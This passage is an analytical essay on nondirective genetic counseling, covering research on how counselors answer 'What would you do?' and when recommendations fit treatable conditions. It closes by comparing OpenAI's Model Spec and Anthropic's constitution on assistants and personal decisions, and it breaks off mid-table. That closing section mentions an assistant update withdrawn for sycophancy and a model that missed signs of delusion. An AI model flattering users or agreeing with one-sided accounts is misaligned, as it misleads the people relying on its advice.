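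Some fertility specialists openly give advice and still leave patients room to reject it. *Reclaiming 'abnormal' embryos after preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (2026) describes a clinic that strongly advises against transferring embryos with certain chromosome abnormalities, including the one that causes Down syndrome. If patients have no realistic alternative and still want to go ahead, the clinic may do the transfer after intensive counseling, and the patients sign a form saying they are acting against medical advice. Unlike the client in Cape Town, these patients know what the clinic thinks and can argue with it. But the clinic also decides whether to transfer the embryo, so they have reason to worry that it will refuse.

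### Relational critics on family and social pressure

Other critics think the dispute focuses too much on the counselor. A client's relationships, religion and limited money also affect her decision, and she may face pressure from her family and from a society that gives disabled children little support. In their view, a counselor who withholds only his or her own influence leaves the client no freer, because these other influences remain and she has lost the help she might have had in resisting them.

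*Value neutrality in genetic counseling* (2001) argues on similar grounds that a neutral counselor does not necessarily preserve a client's autonomy. Clients and their families interpret risk through their own norms, experience of illness and ideas about health, so a counselor needs to know these before deciding which facts are relevant. White took up the same theme in another paper, *Making Responsible Decisions* (1999), which treats genetic decisions as responses to other people and to clients' responsibilities toward them.

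A counselor's refusal to advise can also baffle clients who expect doctors to decide for them. Scott and colleagues report that patients in South Africa's public clinics often defer to health professionals and may expect them to make the decision. The researchers suggest explaining to patients why counselors don't give advice, and allowing counselors to be more flexible.

The relational criticism is persuasive as a description but gives counselors only limited guidance. A counselor can't provide a disabled child with a school, and can make matters worse by inviting a domineering relative into the discussion. In Cape Town, the counselor asked what the client's partner thought, and the client said nothing for three seconds. The criticism supports asking clients whose wishes they are considering and whether anyone is pressuring them, but not adding the counselor's opinion to the pressure they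 are already under.

### Why counselors hold back

Nondirectiveness also has defenders who think it is the most ethical way to help. Gildersleeve and Crowden (2020), in *Now it's your choice*, base their defense on the philosophical problem of other minds. They argue that nobody can enter another person's experience, so a counselor can never really know what is best for a client.

Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all advice, including advice from close friends. Clients also have to guess how they will feel about a child or a test result they don't yet have. In a passage that Gildersleeve and Crowden quote, Kessler made the point more practically by saying that a counselor does not share the client's "life space, life history, and life dilemmas" and will not bear the economic, social and psychological consequences of the decision. Surgeons don't bear the consequences of their advice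 either, but a surgeon and patient usually agree about what counts as a good result.

A counselor's authority is another reason for restraint, because a client who usually defers to doctors may hear an opinion as an instruction. Savulescu would let professionals persuade clients but not coerce them, and that difference is much less clear to a client who doesn't feel able to disagree.

Counselors and clients also disagree about reproduction. One of the Australian counselors told Warton and Vears how difficult it was when a patient ended a pregnancy because of triple X syndrome, in which a girl has an extra X chromosome, usually with very mild effects. The counselor could not see why anyone would do this but still thought it right to support the patient. A different counselor might have agreed with the patient. If both had given their opinions, the advice she received would have depended on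 which of them she saw.

These are good reasons not to recommend an outcome, but they don't justify refusing to help. A counselor who knows little about a client's life has more reason to ask about it, as Kessler and White would want.

### "What would you do if you were me?"

The positions suggest different replies to this question. Kessler would probably want to know why the client asked it, and White would use it to begin a discussion. On Savulescu's model, a doctor with a view would state it and give reasons. Gildersleeve and Crowden would have the counselor explain that counselor and client are different people, so one person's choice might not suit the other.

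Balcom, Veach and colleagues (2013), in *When the topic is you*, interviewed prenatal counselors and found that the most common request for personal information was to know what the counselor would do. Counselors mainly responded by saying what they would do, describing what other patients did, turning the conversation back to the client, or declining to answer. Other research that Greve and colleagues review suggests that clients may ask because they want guidance or reassurance, respect the counselor's opinion, or just want a closer relationship. So a counselor who takes the question literally may misunderstand it.

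Greve and colleagues then tested the replies in an experiment with 147 genetic counselors in North America and 201 women from the American public, recruited online. All read about Katie, a pregnant woman referred for amniocentesis because of her age. She hesitates at the end of the session and asks what the counselor would do. The women imagined being Katie, and the counselors imagined advising her.

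The researchers wrote 20 replies based on what counselors had said in earlier research. They randomly assigned participants to rate either ten replies in which the counselor disclosed something or ten in which the counselor did not. The scale ran from 1 (unskillful) to 6 (skillful), and the researchers left participants to decide what "skillful" meant. These are the average ratings for eight of the replies:

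| What the counselor says | Women | Counselors |
|---|---|---|
| **Replies that disclose nothing** | | |
| It's a difficult question and I can't say | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| I'm not you, and only you can answer that | 3.08 | 3.31 |
| Perhaps you're asking because you feel unsure about the test | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| Let's go over some of the options again | 4.03 | 1.84 |
| It's a tough decision; let's talk through what you're thinking about | 4.98 | 4.99 |
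| **Replies that disclose something** | | |
| Other patients in this situation went ahead | 2.85 | 1.42 |
| I'm not sure, but from what you've said I'd go ahead | 3.40 | 1.59 |
| I'd weigh the reasons for and against, just as you're doing | 4.68 | 4.45 |

The bare refusal did very badly, but the highest-rated of all 20 replies also avoided the question, so refusing to answer was not the most important factor. That reply acknowledged that the decision was hard and offered to talk about it. Replies that stressed how personal the decision was differed in a similar way. "Only you can answer that" scored about 3, but a reply that called the decision personal and then offered to focus on what mattered to Katie scored about 4.5 with both groups.

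The experiment doesn't show that women wanted an opinion either, since the most popular disclosures described how the counselor would think about the decision without saying what the counselor would choose. When the counselor said he or she would have the amniocentesis, the women's average rating was 3.40, just below the middle of the scale. That was well above the 2.10 they gave the bare refusal, although different women rated the two. It was also about twice the counselors' rating, so counselors may overestimate how much clients object to a direct answer. Only 5 percent of these counselors said they were likely to share a personal opinion with a patient.

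Counselors and the women disagreed most about the offer to review the options. Counselors rated it almost as low as the bare refusal, perhaps because it ignored Katie's feelings, but the women rated it fairly well. The women also gave lower ratings than counselors did to the reply that guessed why Katie was asking. This result is awkward for Kessler, because noticing the worry behind a question is a central counseling skill. Some clients may want more information or dislike having a stranger interpret their motives.

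The skill ratings don't measure how much a reply influences the client. Of the disclosures, both groups gave the reply about other patients the lowest average rating, but it resembles the wording that had the largest effect in Dwyer's experiment.

Participants read replies to an imaginary patient, so they could not hear the counselor's tone and had no decision of their own to make. Each kind of reply also had only one wording. Greve and colleagues acknowledge that a skillful reply may not be helpful.

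### Evidence of harm to clients

Evidence from real clients is much thinner. The counselors whom Balcom and colleagues interviewed said that refusing to answer without giving a reason sometimes frustrated clients or damaged the relationship, and that refusals went better when they explained them. But counselors may not have noticed clients who were upset and said nothing. Greve and colleagues also cite research on psychotherapy clients, who responded well to compassionate refusals that came with a reason and described poor ones as "rigid". Those clients were describing their own experience, though therapy gives a client more time to repair a relationship than one or two genetics appointments do.

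In Cape Town, the client laughed when the counselor began to decline her question, then fell silent several times. Scott and colleagues take this as a sign of disappointment. They interviewed counselors and geneticists for the wider project, but they rely on the recording for the client's feelings. Any doubt she felt did not change her decision. The refusal followed a long series of challenges, so it is hard to say how much of her discomfort came from the refusal alone.

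There is reasonable evidence that an unexplained refusal can frustrate people and strain their relationship with a counselor. None of these studies shows that it leads to worse decisions, later regret or lasting distress, but they didn't follow clients for long enough to rule out these effects. To test for them, researchers would have to compare clients who received different kinds of help and ask them about their decisions months later.

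In the clearest account of a professional abandoning a client, the professional was not neutral. A counselor told Warton and Vears about a colleague who had willingly arranged a pregnant woman's prenatal screening. At 20 weeks, the woman learned that the fetus had a complex form of Down syndrome. The colleague then refused to arrange an abortion, and several hospitals passed the woman back and forth because none wanted to take responsibility for her.

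## Where does the rule still hold, and what has replaced it?

Most genetics professionals still accept nondirectiveness for decisions about pregnancy and for tests for diseases that nobody can prevent or treat. Where a test result can lead to effective treatment, many now think they should make recommendations, as other clinicians do. No single principle has replaced the rule. Some proposed replacements change how a counselor talks with clients but still don't allow advice, while others define when advice is appropriate.

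### Dropping the word

By 2003, counselors had spent about thirty years broadening the definition of nondirectiveness from a list of what a counselor must not do to a set of active counseling skills that support the client's autonomy. In *Psychosocial Genetic Counseling in the Post-Nondirective Era*, Jon Weil (2003) argued that the word had little to do with these broad definitions and survived as a "historic relic". Weil wanted the profession to stop treating nondirectiveness as its central principle, but to keep two parts of it, balanced information and restraint about the counselor's own values. In its place, Weil proposed the principle of bringing the psychosocial side of counseling, such as the client's feelings and relationships, into every part of the work.

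Even taking a family history would then be different. Suppose a client mentions that her brother died of muscular dystrophy at nineteen. A counselor who only wanted information would record this and ask about the next relative. A counselor following Weil's approach would ask what living with his illness was like, because her memories of him will affect what a risk figure means to her. The counselor still would not tell her whether to have a test.

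A counselor who already took the supportive reading would hardly notice the change, but many had learned a stricter version. At a workshop Weil led at the National Society of Genetic Counselors' 2003 conference, participants argued both for and against nondirectiveness as the central principle. They also described how hard it had been to adapt their training in it to their jobs. *The relationship of nondirectiveness to genetic counseling* (Weil, Ormond and colleagues, 2006) reports support for a flexible approach, in which a counselor follows the rule more or less closely depending on the family's needs and values, the clinical circumstances and the purpose of the session. For example, a counselor might advise one client to have regular heart scans and leave the next client's decision about amniocentesis entirely to her.

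Flexibility is sensible, but without clearer limits it lets counselors decide for themselves when they may steer, as the Polish geneticists did when they made an exception for "irrational" decisions.

McCarthy Veach, Bartels and LeRoy (2007), in *Coming Full Circle*, tried to describe what counselors should do instead of what they should avoid. They held a day-and-a-half meeting with 23 directors or representatives of 20 North American training programs. They wanted a new model partly because nondirectiveness did not describe practice well. In the 1997 survey by Bartels and colleagues, 96 percent of 383 counselors considered nondirectiveness important, but nearly three quarters said they were sometimes directive.

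The result was the reciprocal-engagement model, which has five tenets and 17 goals. The tenets are that genetic information is key, that the relationship between counselor and patient is integral, that counselors must support patients' autonomy, that patients are resilient, and that their emotions matter. A counselor following the model would combine Kessler's teaching and counseling models. For instance, after explaining a one in four risk, she would ask how the patient had coped with bad news before, and use the answer to help the patient think about the current decision.

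Ten years later, *Elaboration of the Reciprocal-Engagement Model of Genetic Counseling Practice* (2017) found that the model still lacked well-articulated strategies and behaviors, and set out to match strategies to its goals. The paper also kept autonomy as a tenet without settling when a counselor may recommend something.

### Sharing the decision

Elwyn, Gray and Clarke had already considered that question in *Shared decision making and non-directiveness in genetic counselling* (2000). They thought nondirectiveness could be inadequate in two situations. In the first, the counselor wants to make a clinical recommendation for the client's health, such as the regular checks for complications needed by someone with Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder that can weaken the body's main artery. In the second, the counselor wants to make an ethical recommendation for someone else's sake, such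 as advising a man to tell his sister that she may have inherited the same disorder.

For these situations they suggested shared decision making, in which the clinician and the client exchange information, discuss their views, agree on a decision and share responsibility for it. A strictly nondirective counselor would describe the heart scans available to the client with Marfan syndrome and ask what he wanted to do. A counselor sharing the decision could say, "I think you should have these scans regularly. Would anything make that difficult?" If he said he was afraid of hospitals, they would look together for a plan he could accept.

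Elwyn and colleagues meant this to complement nondirectiveness and conceded that there was little empirical work on it. Sharing responsibility would answer the complaint that counselors protect themselves by leaving the whole decision to the client. But a counselor can share responsibility for a decision and still not have to live with its consequences. Doheny and colleagues make this point about Huntington's disease, where the result will affect the patient profoundly and the counselor very little, and they think nondirectiveness is more useful there.

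They also describe shared decision making as a method for choices between evenly balanced options, whereas Elwyn and colleagues recommended it partly for cases where the clinician thinks one option is better. Shared decision making is therefore hardly better defined than nondirectiveness, the rule it was supposed to improve on.

A counselor can use both shared decision making and nondirectiveness in one appointment. Söhner and colleagues cite a review of 38 studies of prenatal counseling, which concluded that neither approach works when applied rigidly. It recommended shared decision making for the informative parts of a session and nondirectiveness for the sensitive parts. For example, a counselor might work out with a couple which tests would explain an abnormal scan, then stop offering views when the couple begins to discuss whether to continue the pregnancy.

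### Making recommendations

Jamal, Schupmann and Berkman (2019) argue in *An ethical framework for genetic counseling in the genomic era* that earlier attempts to move beyond nondirectiveness still put autonomy ahead of other important values. They want counselors to commit more explicitly to beneficence and non-maleficence, the duties to do good and avoid harm, and to understand autonomy more broadly. They offer six considerations for deciding whether a recommendation is acceptable or even desirable, including the counselor's relationship with the patient, the counselor's role and the patient's family.

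In an interview that the National Society of Genetic Counselors published as *Re-examining Nondirectiveness*, Leila Jamal said that cancer patients now receive so much genomic data that they need clear, tailored recommendations, and that colleagues in cardiac genetics felt the same. Patients do not have to follow the recommendation, but the counselor must tell them what the evidence shows and how similar patients fared, which is different from reporting what those patients chose.

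A client whose mother and uncle both had bowel cancer in their forties might ask this counselor whether to have a genetic test. The counselor would say yes and explain why, but in another case might advise against testing. Jamal thinks the framework is relevant wherever people order inappropriate tests, and a strictly nondirective counselor has no good way to tell a client that the test she wants would be useless.

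This approach works best when counselor and client agree about what would be good for the client. Nearly everyone wants to avoid bowel cancer, but people disagree about whether it is better to know that they will develop Huntington's disease. Jamal expects counselors to disagree more as their work diversifies, and accepts that they may weigh the same values differently. So two counselors could use the framework conscientiously and give the same client different advice.

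### Codes and laws

The American code of ethics for genetic counselors does not forbid recommendations. It draws on beneficence as well as autonomy, and its strictest requirements concern the counselor's own interests and beliefs. The National Society of Genetic Counselors expects members to serve clients regardless of personal biases, disclose conflicts of interest, and refer clients elsewhere when a counselor's values may get in the way. A counselor who can't discuss abortion without showing disapproval should therefore refer the client to another counselor. But a counselor who thinks a client should have a cancer test can say so, as long as the client remains free to refuse.

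American physicians have a different code. The American Medical Association's *Genetic Testing & Counseling* (2022) still tells doctors to follow "standards of nondirective counseling" and not to impose their personal moral values. But it says they should not encourage testing unless an effective therapy can prevent or ease the condition, which implies that they may encourage it when such a therapy exists.

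Eichinger and colleagues explain that German and Swiss law requires nondirective genetic counseling for predictive tests, prenatal tests and tests for family planning. Before a diagnostic test on someone who is already ill, the doctor must counsel the patient about the test but only has to offer full genetic counseling.

This usually puts the rule where clients' values matter most, but not always. Testing a healthy woman for a harmful BRCA variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, is predictive, so the law requires nondirective counseling even though the result could lead to treatment that saves her life. The legal line can also be hard to apply. In *'It's a nightmare'*, some geneticists thought that formal genetic counseling and the conversation before a diagnostic test had different requirements, including on whether they could make recommendations, while others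 did not make this distinction.

### When a child could be treated

The 20 German and Swiss geneticists defined nondirectiveness differently but agreed somewhat more about where it belonged. Several said it was most important in reproductive decisions, or belonged only there. They thought that whether to end a pregnancy was the hardest decision of all, and that when parents asked for advice, a geneticist should offer different perspectives and stress how personal the decision was. A few still made exceptions, including one who openly objected to abortions he or she considered unjustified.

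Many of the geneticists were much more willing to recommend a test when a sick child might benefit. One said they could not in good conscience be nondirective about tumors or spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that doctors can now treat. Another described telling the parents of a newborn with a metabolic abnormality that a genetic test was like an X-ray or an MRI and "must be done". The same geneticist was very nondirective when a diagnosis was unlikely to change a child's care, and could understand parents who felt that such a child mainly needed support and love.

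Some disagreed and wanted to stay nondirective even about diagnostic tests for a sick child, because a diagnosis can be hard for parents to bear when the outlook is poor and nothing can be done. Opinions also differed on unsolicited findings, which are results unrelated to the reason for the test.

The geneticists gave three reasons why their field had been less directive than the rest of medicine: the history of eugenics, the effect of genetic findings on whole families, and the lack of treatments. Only the lack of treatments has changed much, which would explain why the rule has weakened most for treatable conditions.

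These interviews were about genome sequencing in children, and the researchers had not planned to ask about nondirectiveness. Because 18 of the 20 participants still discussed it in detail, their answers are less likely to have been prepared. However, the focus on children probably made them think more about treatable patients than they would in a prenatal clinic. All 20 were also physicians, who may be more willing to recommend a test than counselors without medical training.

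Some geneticists in *'It's a nightmare'* made exceptions based on the parents instead of the disease. They said they preferred not to answer "What would you do?" but would if the parents seemed very helpless because of their intellect, command of the language or lack of time. This may be kind, but it means that geneticists are most likely to give their opinion to the parents least able to question it.

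### Counselors' own values

Warton and Vears interviewed 23 Australian counselors about prenatal blood screening, where the rule remains strong. Some counselors were uncomfortable when patients ended pregnancies because of conditions that seemed mild or the sex of the fetus. Most said this did not affect their recommendations. None had needed or wanted to withdraw from a case, though a few would consider it if they felt unable to help the patient decide.

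The counselors dealt with their discomfort partly through supervision, in which a counselor talks over difficult cases with another professional. One counselor described using it to examine their own biases. On this view, a counselor with strong opinions can still be nondirective, but has to notice those opinions and discuss them outside the patient's appointment. The study relies on the counselors' own accounts, though.

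The counselors were much less tolerant of colleagues who let their values limit a patient's options. All but one thought that a professional who objected to abortion must at least refer the patient to someone who would help. They disagreed about whether the professional should tell the patient about the objection. One hoped that patients "would be protected from knowing that", while another wanted the professional to be open. Hearing about the objection might make a patient feel judged, but it would also explain the referral.

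Outside the genetics professions, some advice to clinicians on reproductive decisions is even stricter. *Haematologists as Genetic Counsellors for Haemoglobinopathies* is written for blood specialists who see couples at risk of having a child with an inherited blood disorder such as sickle cell disease. It advises them to support the couple's reasoning while "absolutely avoiding expressing an opinion", even when the couple asks for one.

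### Which decisions have a medically better answer?

The proposals, codes and interviews point to a working distinction. Counselors can recommend an option when the decision has a medically better answer, which means that good evidence shows one option leads to better health and nearly everyone in that position would want the result. They should be nondirective when the decision depends on the client's values, as it does when the options lead to different kinds of life and reasonable people disagree about which is preferable.

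Resnicow, Delacroix and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling*, work this out in most detail. They count a test as clearly beneficial if it has a reasonable chance of finding a variant that would substantially change the medical care of the patient or relatives, and if there is substantive evidence that the change would improve their health. These are some of their examples:

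| Clear medical benefit | Depends on the patient's preferences |
|---|---|
| Screening all newborns | Prenatal screening for chromosome conditions |
| Testing for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, if the patient meets clinical guidelines | Testing for Huntington's disease |
| Testing for inherited heart muscle disease | Carrier screening before pregnancy |
| Telling relatives about a known hereditary condition | Continuing or ending a pregnancy |

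The medical case for the same test can vary between pregnancies. A woman with an ordinary pregnancy may reasonably not want prenatal testing. If a scan shows several abnormalities, the medical case for testing is stronger, because a diagnosis might affect where she should give birth or whether doctors could treat the fetus before birth. She still has to weigh the risk of miscarriage. Resnicow and colleagues suggest that counselors generally remain neutral in gray areas like this.

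For both kinds of decision, they recommend motivational interviewing, a method that therapists developed to treat alcohol problems. The therapist helps people find their own reasons for changing instead of telling them to change. With a clearly beneficial test, the counselor would draw out the patient's reasons for having it and encourage them. If the decision depended on preferences, the counselor would do less of this and help the patient compare the options.

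Resnicow and colleagues call the first kind of conversation "directional" rather than "directive" because it has a goal but the counselor's tone respects the patient's autonomy. The counselor still steers the patient by asking questions that favor one answer, much like the one-sided questions in Wroe and Salkovskis's experiments, and the patient may not realize it. Resnicow and colleagues allow clear advice in some circumstances, such as when the patient asks for it.

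### A newborn with a treatable disease

Suppose routine screening suggests that a newborn has phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body can't properly break down part of the protein in food. Without treatment it usually causes severe intellectual disability, but a special diet started soon after birth largely prevents this. The parents feel their baby has had enough needles and want to wait a few months before confirming the result.

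A counselor should tell the parents plainly to have the baby tested now. The evidence is strong, and the parents presumably want a healthy child as much as the counselor does. The decision also mainly affects the baby, who has no say in it, so the parents' right to run their own lives counts for less than it would if the test were on themselves. The counselor should still ask why they want to wait, since they may have misunderstood the result or may fear what comes next.

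The answer is less clear when treatment can't do much. One reason given in the German and Swiss interviews for testing an acutely ill newborn quickly is that a diagnosis with a poor outlook can spare the baby further examinations and attempts at treatment. That is a good reason to recommend the test, but whether to continue intensive treatment after such a diagnosis depends much more on what the parents think is best for a child who may not live long.

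### Surgery for a BRCA variant

A woman whose mother and aunt both had breast cancer before 45 faces several kinds of decisions. If she meets the guidelines for a BRCA test, Resnicow and colleagues think the counselor should encourage her to take it. If she has a harmful variant, the counselor can also recommend that she tell her sister, which Elwyn and colleagues call an ethical recommendation.

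American guidelines have long recommended that women with these variants have their ovaries and fallopian tubes removed, usually once they have finished having children, because no reliable screening exists for ovarian cancer. Having the operation at some point is therefore the medically better choice, but the timing depends partly on each woman's values, since surgery ends her chance of conceiving naturally and brings on early menopause.

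The guidelines call for discussing breast removal instead of recommending it to everyone. The surgery prevents most of the cancers, while regular scans aim to catch a cancer early. One woman may be unable to live with the wait between scans, and another may find losing her breasts worse than the extra risk. The counselor should be frank that surgery lowers the risk of cancer far more than scans do, but should not tell the patient which to choose. A test result can therefore be medically useful without settling what the patient should do.

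### Continuing a pregnancy

When a couple learn that their fetus has Down syndrome, medical evidence can't settle whether they should continue the pregnancy. Doctors can estimate the chance of a heart defect, but the couple have to decide what kind of family life they want and can manage, and whether they think abortion is acceptable. Nondirectiveness applies here in full, but on the supportive reading the counselor can still correct mistakes and ask each partner what worries them most.

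But a counselor's own values can affect which decisions she sees as medical. A doctor who thinks of Down syndrome only as a disease may consider ending the pregnancy medically better, while one who believes that abortion harms a patient may consider it medically better to continue. To guard against this, a counselor can ask whether nearly all clients in the same position would want the outcome she is about to recommend. Nearly all would want treatment for phenylketonuria, but couples who receive a diagnosis of Down syndrome differ in what they choose.

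Even here, some smaller decisions have a medically better answer. If the couple continue the pregnancy, the counselor can recommend a detailed scan of the baby's heart and, if it finds a serious defect, advise them to plan the birth at a hospital that treats newborns with heart defects.

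## What do AI companies tell their assistants to do about personal decisions?

Genetic counselors have largely settled on recommending an option when nearly everyone would want the result, and making no recommendation when the choice depends on the client's values. AI companies have to make a similar distinction across a much wider range of decisions, and some have published rules about it. Since 2024, OpenAI has published successive versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Anthropic has a document it calls a constitution. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026.

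OpenAI and Anthropic mostly ask for something close to the supportive reading of nondirectiveness, in which the assistant helps people reason and leaves the choice to them. They differ on whether it should also give an opinion. These policies describe intended behavior, which may differ from how the models behave in tests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models already do.

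### "Should I break up with my boyfriend?"

OpenAI first took a clear public position on personal decisions on August 4, 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It said that when a user asks something like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think the decision over by asking questions and going through the arguments on each side, rather than settle the question for them. The company summed this up as "guiding—not deciding" and promised new behavior for "high-stakes personal decisions", a category it didn't define.

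The statement was partly a response to sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of good advice. Earlier that year, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company also admitted that one of its models had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A sycophantic assistant is a bad judge of relationships because it hears one side and tends to agree with it. Refusing to give a verdict removes the most obvious way of agreeing, but the assistant could still favor the user's view by, for example, listing five reasons to leave and one to stay.

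Under both readings of nondirectiveness, the assistant would decline to answer, but only the supportive reading calls for the questions. The information-only reading would also leave the assistant with very little to do. A couple asking about cystic fibrosis need a counselor to explain the genetics, but someone asking about a boyfriend already knows far more about him than the assistant does. Carl Rogers's therapy clients were in much the same position.

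### The October 2025 Model Spec

The October 27 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes a similar question from a user who is no longer sure they like their partner. The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and then asks the user to think back to when things started to change and what felt different. The rejected reply begins "Honestly? Yes" and tells the user that merely asking the question shows the relationship is over. OpenAI objects that this reply answers the question for the user.

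The approved reply is much better than a bare refusal and resembles one that did well in the experiment by Greve and colleagues. But its question directs the user's attention only to what has gone wrong, and Wroe and Salkovskis's experiments suggest that one-sided questions can steer people. To balance it, the assistant would also have to ask what is still good about the relationship.

The rejected reply is easy to reject because it is glib as well as directive. OpenAI didn't include the reply that counselors disagree about most, in which the assistant says which way it leans, gives its reasons and admits how little it knows. The August statement appears to exclude that reply, but the two examples don't show whether OpenAI would accept it.

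The break-up example appears under the heading "Respect real-world ties", among rules meant to keep users from becoming isolated or dependent on the assistant. In a neighboring example, a user is thinking of cutting off all their friends. In the approved reply, the assistant accepts that a short break may be fine, but warns that cutting everyone off could make the user lonelier and suggests telling the friends how the user feels. So the assistant stays out of the decision about the boyfriend but leans toward keeping the friends. OpenAI seems to view isolation much as counselors view an untreated metabolic disease, as something nearly everyone would be better off avoiding. The Spec's approved reply is firmer still when a user asks how to starve without anyone noticing. The assistant says this is not healthy and offers to discuss alternatives.

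Elsewhere, the 2025 Spec is closer to the information-only reading. In one example, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved reply sets out the advantages and drawbacks of each and offers more information. OpenAI rejected a reply that recommended a shelter, because its moralizing tone might alienate people with good reasons to choose a breeder. The approved reply includes no questions about whether the user has children, a garden or experience with dogs, although a good adviser would want to know.

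The Spec also doesn't require value neutrality about private choices. When a user asks if it's okay to celebrate Independence Day, the approved reply begins "Absolutely!", which OpenAI describes as respecting personal choice. Susan Michie's team would have counted that reply as a directive remark. Such reassurance is harmless here, but it would matter more to a user who wanted approval for leaving a marriage.

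### Steering and moral questions

Another rule in the 2025 Spec forbids the assistant to steer the user, directly or indirectly, "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI says this steering could include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, emphasizing some viewpoints and omitting others, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. Counselors have similarly concluded that withholding facts and staying silent can steer people.

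But this definition of steering is too narrow for genetic counseling, because it applies only when the assistant has an agenda. The backward-looking question about the boyfriend and the order in which the assistant lists the options may influence the user without serving any agenda. The rule prohibits the kind of pressure a eugenicist would apply, but is less useful against the kind that well-meaning counselors apply by accident.

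OpenAI's 2025 default on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, was for the assistant to explain the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The assistant was still supposed to say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and not to pretend that an easy question is difficult. For example, it should just say yes if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

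OpenAI's main justification for its neutrality concerns power. The 2025 Spec says the goal of an AI assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". In March 2026, OpenAI added that it did not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This resembles the first reason for nondirectiveness, which was to limit the power of governments and professionals over private decisions. The self-protective reason also has a counterpart, since one of the 2025 Spec's three overall aims is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI doesn't connect that aim to the break-up rule, but a company is harder to blame for what happens if its assistant never tells anyone to leave a partner.

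### What the October 2026 version changed

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced the 2025 text with a version built on five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". This is close to the view of autonomy as a capacity that may need help.

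OpenAI's wording has moved in this direction since the first version. The change took less than three years, compared with about thirty for a similar change among counselors. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults, a rule of non-interference. By February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* asked models to help users "make their own best decisions" and to avoid steering them with an agenda.

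In the most relevant new passage, which appears in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI describes two ways a model can go wrong. A model that follows instructions only literally, or that seeks immediate approval, fails people in situations they didn't anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse".

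OpenAI tells its model to consider how the user might react to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to reflect. For example, if the user seems likely to regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them think again. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz paraphrases the position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots.

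The doctor in the Shanghai training course guessed what his Muslim patient would decide, which is the mistake OpenAI describes. Under the new passage, he should have told her what he knew and asked about her faith.

The passage also resembles the modest version of Mary White's proposal, in which the counselor raises any problem and then accepts the client's answer. The passage has the same weak point as White's fuller version. A model has to predict what the user might regret to choose which considerations to raise, and OpenAI's passage doesn't limit how often the model may raise them. The counselor in Cape Town could have described each of her questions as a chance for the client to reflect.

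### What survives from 2025

The newer version keeps much of the older thinking. Mowshowitz, who compared the two, considers them philosophically and practically similar. The red-line principles are unchanged, including OpenAI's commitment not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users is basically the same. Constantin reports that the model should still approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

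OpenAI's position on opinions may have changed. In 2025, an assistant asked whether it believed in affirmative action could reply that it had no opinion, though it would write a one-sided argument on request. When a user insisted that it pick a side in a debate, the approved reply was to flip an imaginary coin. According to Constantin, the model can now take a side when asked. Little has changed if this only means arguing a side on request, but if the model can give a view of its own, OpenAI has moved toward the geneticists who answer when asked "What would you do?"

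The two break-up replies come from the superseded text. They are good evidence of how OpenAI interpreted its principle in 2025, but they can't settle what its models should say now. The newer examples may not settle it either, since Mowshowitz complains that many of them have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases, a fault the 2025 pair shared.

OpenAI also removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake because they are more than style. Seymour Kessler, who wanted kindness in every counseling session, would probably have agreed. The new Spec does, however, include care as one of its five values.

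### Frank advice in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference.

The constitution is more favorable to advice than OpenAI's August statement. Anthropic wants Claude's advice to be frank, suited to the person's situation and based on care instead of defensive caution. Claude should give honest opinions even when people don't want to hear them. If a plan looks mistaken, Claude should say so and still respect the person's final decision. Under these principles, Claude could tell the user with the boyfriend that leaving sounds like the better choice and explain why. This comes close to Julian Savulescu's model of arguing for a view without imposing it. Proponents of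 the supportive reading would disagree about whether it is still nondirective.

Anthropic says users have the right to make decisions about their own lives. It regards paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful and counts unrequested lectures as a sign of excessive caution. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, its assistant, Claude, has to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and should generally favor autonomy.

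Claude should also consider people's long-term well-being and encourage them to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. To do this, Claude has to guess what a person would think after reflecting, and OpenAI warns its models not to act on that kind of guess. Both companies want an assistant that looks beyond the user's immediate request without taking over the decision, but neither can specify exactly when looking beyond the request becomes taking over.

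Anthropic asks for much more restraint on public controversies. By default, Claude should present the main views fairly, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If a user asks for its view, it may politely decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. This restraint applies to questions such as the ethics of abortion, on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome.

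### Three rules that are easy to confuse

People often use "neutral" for three things in these documents: neutrality on public controversies, restraint about a user's own choice, and honesty about facts. A pregnant user could ask questions that involve all three. The table applies the October 2025 Model Spec to her questions because the Spec assigned each rule a level of authority.

| The user's question | Rule that applies | What the assistant should do | Who could override the rule |
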